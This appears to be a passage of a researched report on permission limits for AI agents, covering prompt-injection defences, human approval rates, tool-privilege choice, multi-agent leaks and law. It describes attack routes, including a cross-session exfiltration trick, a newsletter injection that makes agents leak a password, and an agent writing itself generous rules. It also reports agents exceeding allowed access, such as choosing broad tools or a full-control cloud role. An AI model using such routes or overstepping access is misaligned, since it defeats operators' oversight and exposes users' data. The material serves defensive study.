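| Muruaga's system | AgentDojo, data theft and unauthorised transfers, by its developer | From 75–100% to 0% | 8.6 to 13.9 percentage points fewer |

The third and fourth rows come from *Kairos* (2026), which presents a competing defence. They allow the fairest comparison because both systems were tested on the same tasks with the same agent models. CaMeL let almost no attacks through but completed about half as many tasks as Progent. It might have performed better if its own designers had run the test, since a rival team has little reason to tune it. The results in the other rows come from different models and settings, so differences of a few points between them mean little.

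Shi and colleagues measured Progent's 1.0% attack success rate with the system set to approve every change that widened its rules, to imitate a careless user. The figure therefore mostly shows how well a language model writes rules, and doesn't test Progent's main guarantee. Attackers succeeded 2.5% of the time when the rules stayed as first written, and never when a person reviewed the first rules and each widening. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its rules, which people easily get wrong.

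Testing only against fixed attacks also makes a defence look stronger than it is. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, these got past Progent 3.6% of the time, compared with 1.5% for an existing attack.

The benchmarks may also overstate how much newer models need these defences. In the tests of *aiAuthZ*, two 2026 models resisted AgentDojo's standard attack in the banking tasks without added defences, though each condition had only 20 trials. But an attacker who can send thousands of emails needs only one to work, and Muruaga cites a public contest with 272,000 attacks in which attacks succeeded against all 13 leading models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

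### If the agent itself wants more access

Nearly all of these tests involve an outsider who fools a well-behaved agent. Few provide much evidence about an agent that seeks more access for its own ends, so each guarantee needs to be checked separately for that case.

CaMeL's main protection is to keep hostile data away from the model that writes the plan, which does not help if that model is the problem. Its checks on each tool call would still apply. The Rule of Two has the same gap, since an agent that never reads a stranger's text can satisfy the rule while keeping the other two properties, which are the ones it would need to misuse its access.

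Progent's check on each call also applies when the agent itself is the threat, because the program compares the call with the rules regardless of why the agent made it. The way the rules are written is a weakness, however. In the main tests, GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the rules, and the system accepted the first set without review. A model trying to gain more access could therefore write itself generous rules at the start and never need to request a change. People should write or review the first set themselves, or at least have an unrelated model do it. An agent can also argue for a wider rule much more persuasively than a malicious email can.

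Ma and Schmid assume that the agent's whole program may be hostile and may forge requests, alter recipients and replay old approvals. Their executor is meant to refuse all of these. However, their 0.6% figure comes from ordinary prompt injection, so it does not measure how well the executor protects against a hostile program.

Muruaga's experiment comes closest to testing a hostile agent. In 609 combinations of task and attack, he inserted the attacker's chosen action into the agent's work regardless of what the model would have done. No theft of data or money succeeded, but 18 other attacks did. In 14 of them, the harmful action was of the same type as the legitimate one, such as adding a calendar entry, and the system could not distinguish the two. The results also depend on a complete list of forbidden combinations. In a different benchmark, removing one pair from the list raised successful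 data theft from 0% to 39.9%.

Inserting an action is still a poor test of how the system would handle an agent that plans around the rules. Muruaga also tried 24 attacks designed with full knowledge of his system, and it stopped 23. The one that worked was split across two sessions. The system keeps its record of an agent's actions only until the session ends, so an agent could read a confidential file in one session and send it out in the next. Any agent that keeps notes between sessions, as most office agents do, could carry out this attack.

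Both designs also rely on the agent being unable to break into the machines that do the checking. After the July incident at OpenAI, that assumption is questionable. The safest arrangement is to run the checking program on a separate computer, as *aiAuthZ* does, and to give the agent no credential for that computer. The computer should accept only requests to act.

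## What permission limits cost, and where they fail

A checking program on a separate computer can enforce whatever rules its operator writes. But someone has to write good rules, answer the requests that the program passes on, and leave the rules in place when they slow the work down. Limits can fail at any of these points even if the program never makes a mistake.

### Narrow agents do less

In their framework for agents that deal with other organisations, Reid and colleagues write that an operator can make an agent easier to control by restricting its scope and the actions available to it, but the agent then has less freedom to act and far fewer uses. They think such limits suit simple jobs that need slightly more flexibility than ordinary software offers, such as turning customers' documents into structured data. Willison quotes a security paper's similar point that more autonomy and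 power make an agent more useful but "correlate directly with increased risk".

The furniture shop's server agent never needed access to billing or email, so the shop lost nothing by withholding it. Restricting access that an agent needs occasionally makes more work for people. Suppose the invoice agent handles 400 invoices a month and its rules send 40 of them to the finance manager, who spends six minutes on each. That takes her four hours a month, compared with 40 hours if she approved every payment. Loosening the rules so that only ten invoices reached her would save another three hours. But the 30 she no longer saw would probably include invoices from new suppliers or with changed bank details, where fraud is most likely.

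Limits also need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, as safe but high-maintenance. Someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. An agent whose tasks change every week therefore takes more effort to confine than one that only pays invoices.

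### People approve almost everything

One way around the trade-off is to give the agent wide access and have a person approve its risky actions, but this check may be weak in practice. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because most commands are safe. If one command in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will still approve the other 99. Anthropic therefore commissioned a better test, in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Anthropic compared their decisions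 with those of auto mode, in which a classifier (a separate model that judges each action before it runs) replaces most human approvals.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%, because the testers stopped six commands that the classifier let through. The testers also rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

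Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had none of their own code at risk. Someone guarding a live customer database would probably check more carefully. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. These figures depend on another model's grading of the harm, and part of the gap may come from differences in the work, since users chose their own mode.

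The classifier makes mistakes too. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, it missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated an earlier user message as consent. For instance, asking Claude to tidy up a proposed change does not authorise it to overwrite the project's history. The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so the agent's arguments cannot affect its decision. Even so, Anthropic advises against substituting it for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

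People seem to review better when an agent asks them about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections may have nothing to do with safety, but the higher rate suggests that people read the plans. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting how many requests each reviewer handles and sending people only the actions that are risky or hard to reverse. They also recommend planting known errors among the requests to measure how many the reviewers catch. The furniture shop could put one false invoice a month in the finance manager's queue. If she approves it, the shop knows its approval step is not working.

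Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often when something looked wrong. Anthropic cautions, in text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may have changed a default setting to suit themselves. Watching and interrupting can be sensible for slow, reversible work, but it offers no protection against an agent that deletes a database in one command.

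### Access the task does not need

An agent that logs in as an employee can open everything the employee can, including systems the employee no longer needs. Suppose a shop's bookkeeper once covered for a colleague in payroll, and nobody removed her access afterwards. She may not have opened the payroll system for years, but an invoice agent using her login could try it the first time it can't find a bank account number.

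Giving the agent its own identity prevents this inheritance, but the agent can still choose broader tools than it needs from those its operator provides. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, which used 544 simulated cases. Each case offered six tools, three narrow and three broad, any of which could do the job. For example, to answer a question about someone's calendar, an agent might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that also opens email and files. The researchers introduced temporary faults in the narrow tools, such as connection errors, to see what the agent would try next.

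Six of the eleven models used a broad tool in more than 30% of cases when a narrow one was still untried. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Even the models with low rates used broad tools much more often after failures. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only five cases, but chose one in 13 cases after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two.

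Counting all of these as mistakes is strict. An employee whose first two attempts had failed might also try something more powerful, and the agent could not know whether the third narrow tool would work. The finding still matters to operators, because a brief network fault can lead an agent to use administrator access. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark for the same problem, identifies two more causes. When asked to deal with several items, models choose a tool that covers all of them even though they could use a narrow tool repeatedly. And when a narrow tool lacks an optional feature, they switch to a more powerful tool that has it.

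Yang and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt helped only a little once tools began to fail, while additional training substantially reduced the unnecessary use of broad tools. Most operators can't retrain a model, but they can withhold broad tools and grant them only for the occasional job that requires them. They also need to watch for agents that give others broad access. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full control over the cloud account, and the classifier caught the mismatch.

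### Limits that someone set up wrongly

Claude Code users can write rules that let certain commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users had written at least one such rule. It also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files, open network connections and start other programs, so the second kind of rule restricts almost nothing. About 48% of users have therefore effectively removed the limit if these percentages refer to all users, or about 24% if they refer only to those who have written a rule.

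Auto mode suspends such rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete.

An agent can also keep following a mistaken limit after someone has corrected it. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company means to let its purchasing agent spend $10,000 but authorises $20,000. It corrects the figure while the agent is negotiating with a supplier. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to pay more than $10,000, and the company has to rely on the marketplace's dispute process. The agent should have checked its authority again at the moment of purchase. A cooling-off period would also give the company time to cancel before the supplier ships anything.

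Specialists make such mistakes too, as Anthropic's misconfigured test environments showed. Reading the settings may not reveal them, so Reid and colleagues suggest having testers take the model's place and try to break out of its limits. At the furniture shop, an engineer could log in with the server agent's credential and try to delete a disk that nobody needs. If the deletion succeeds, the rule against deleting disks isn't being enforced.

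### Permissions that are harmless apart

Suppose the shop adds two more agents. One manages its records and can read the company's password store, but it cannot send anything outside the company. The other writes the newsletter and answers customers' replies. It can email anyone but cannot open the password store. The two can message each other because the newsletter agent needs customers' first names.

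An attacker replies to the newsletter with hidden instructions telling the newsletter agent to get the supplier portal password from the records agent and include it in its answer. The newsletter agent asks for the password, and the records agent treats the request as legitimate and sends it. Reid and colleagues note that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. The newsletter agent then mails the password to the attacker, though both agents have used only the permissions they were supposed to have.

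A reviewer who examined the agents one at a time would have approved both, because the records agent has no way to send a password out and the newsletter agent has no passwords to send. This reasoning is correct for each agent alone, but the leak depends on what the two can do together.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) would also allow both agents, because each has only two of the three risky properties. The newsletter agent reads strangers' text and communicates with the outside world, while the records agent has access to private data and can change things. The rule counts communicating externally and changing things as one property, so together the agents have all three. The rule would catch the problem if the shop applied it to every group of agents that can exchange messages. But Meta warns that a user may still confirm a risky action without looking, and that some useful background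 jobs do not fit the rule.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives the problem a mathematical form. Let *r* stand for reading secrets, *s* for sending mail outside, *m* for exchanging messages, and *f* for the forbidden result, a leaked secret. One rule connects them:

{r, s, m} → f.

The closure of a set, written cl, is everything an agent or group of agents can obtain by applying such rules until nothing new appears. For the two agents separately,

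cl({r, m}) = {r, m} and cl({s, m}) = {s, m}.

Neither contains *f*. Combining their permissions gives

cl({r, s, m}) = {r, s, m, f}.

Two sets of permissions can each be safe but unsafe when combined. Checking each set separately cannot reveal the danger, because the rule applies only when all three permissions are present.

Spera, who works for a software company and has filed for a patent on his methods, acknowledges that the proof is simple and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. He also proposes a practical check. The operator first works out the smallest sets of permissions that lead to a forbidden result, then, before adding an agent, checks whether all the agents' combined permissions would contain any of those sets. The second step is quick, but the first can take impractically long in a large system.

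The check is useful only if the operator knows the rules. OpenAI's agents turned a software server into a message board, so a reviewer who assumed the agents could not communicate would have left out *m*. The operator also has many combinations to check, since twenty agents form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

A single agent can also combine its permissions in this way, as the office assistant did with its mailbox and phone. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this semantic privilege escalation. A program that checks each tool call separately will not catch it. Passwords on the database may not be enough either. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026), a benchmark for groups of agents, found that planted instructions could expose data despite access controls.

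The simplest remedy is to remove one of the permissions that the leak requires. The newsletter agent has to send mail and the records agent has to read records, but the two do not need to exchange free text. The shop could replace their messages with a form in which the newsletter agent supplies a customer number and receives a first name, and a program would reject anything else. Reid and colleagues recommend such structured exchanges throughout their framework, partly because they give the operator a convenient place to log and check what passes between agents.

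They also advise operators to test the agents together in a sandbox, starting with a few agents and a small set of actions. Some failures appear only after many rounds of interaction, so a short test may miss them. When another firm's agents are involved, neither firm can test the whole system alone. The firms can test jointly, or each can build stand-ins for the other's agents, but the stand-ins will be only as realistic as the firm's guesses about how those agents work.

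### Whether firms will keep their limits

Many Claude Code users have already loosened their permission limits. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or approval prompts for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The share of users with rules that skip approval was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. These users are software developers, who may accept more risk than a hospital or bank would, but they also know better than most people what a bad command can do.

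Competition also pushes firms to give up manual approval. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes. If auto mode caused the whole difference, a firm that kept manual approval would submit a fifth fewer changes than a rival that gave it up. Part of the difference probably comes from the kind of team that adopts auto mode early, and more code changes do not necessarily mean better software. A manager under pressure to deliver may still find the figure persuasive.

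Reid and colleagues expect fully automated arrangements to outcompete those that keep a person involved in some cases, because they are faster and more efficient. They add that market forces do little to prevent some of the resulting harms, such as people's loss of control over their own lives, because these do not show up as business losses. Competition can also eliminate a safeguard that protects the business, if the safeguard is a daily burden and the accident it prevents is rare.

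But removing an approval step does not always weaken a limit. Anthropic began making auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026 and extended the change to most Claude apps that autumn. If its tests are roughly right, most users went from a check that caught few dangerous commands to one that caught most of them. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because constant approval requests were pushing its engineers to turn off the checks. Firms are more likely to keep a limit that rarely interrupts legitimate work.

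Administrators can also take the decision away from individual users by fixing one mode for the whole organisation or disabling auto mode. An engineer can then no longer loosen the rules, but the organisation can still loosen them for everyone.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders depend largely on what developers choose to publish to judge how well these safeguards work. Anthropic has disclosed its classifier's miss rates and how few real cases one of those rates is based on. This is more useful than a general assurance of safety, although Anthropic also chose the tests and the comparisons.

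Attack success rates vary widely depending on which models and permission settings are compared, as a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs shows. The testers ran 72 attacks with planted instructions ten times each. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode of OpenAI's coding agent. With permission checks off, an average of 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

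The Claude models already resisted nearly every attack in this test, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. Someone who saw only these results could easily credit auto mode with the models' own resistance. OpenAI's permission mode prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against its model. The test left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser tools, and OpenAI has since updated its permission mode.

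Information about failures is harder to get. Reid and colleagues say that organisations discover incidents internally and systematically fail to share them. Each operator may then have to learn from its own accident that the same combination of permissions is dangerous.

### What the law requires

Several governments have started to address loss of control. Stix and colleagues describe two measures already in place and a proposed US law:

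| Measure | What it asks for on loss of control |
|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025 | Developers of the most advanced models should identify, respond to and report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control |
| The EU *Code of Practice* | Developers who follow it must assess and mitigate loss of control as a systemic risk |
| The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | The US Department of Energy would evaluate the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios |

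None of the duties Stix and colleagues describe limits what an agent may access. The EU code comes closest, because a developer could meet the duty to mitigate by restricting its agents' access, but the developer could instead change the model or monitor it more closely. California's reporting duty applies after an incident, though regulators could learn from the reports which kinds of access cause the most trouble.

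These duties also fall mainly on AI developers, but their customers often decide what an agent can access. The furniture shop could give its server agent the administrator's credential for the whole cloud account without breaching any of these duties. If the shop's customer records then leaked, it might be liable under data-protection or contract law. But Reid and colleagues note that many such laws rest on general principles, and that nobody has yet worked out how those apply to what agents do.

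NIST's voluntary practices do recommend least-privilege access, but they are meant for companies that train or test agents, not for customers like the shop.
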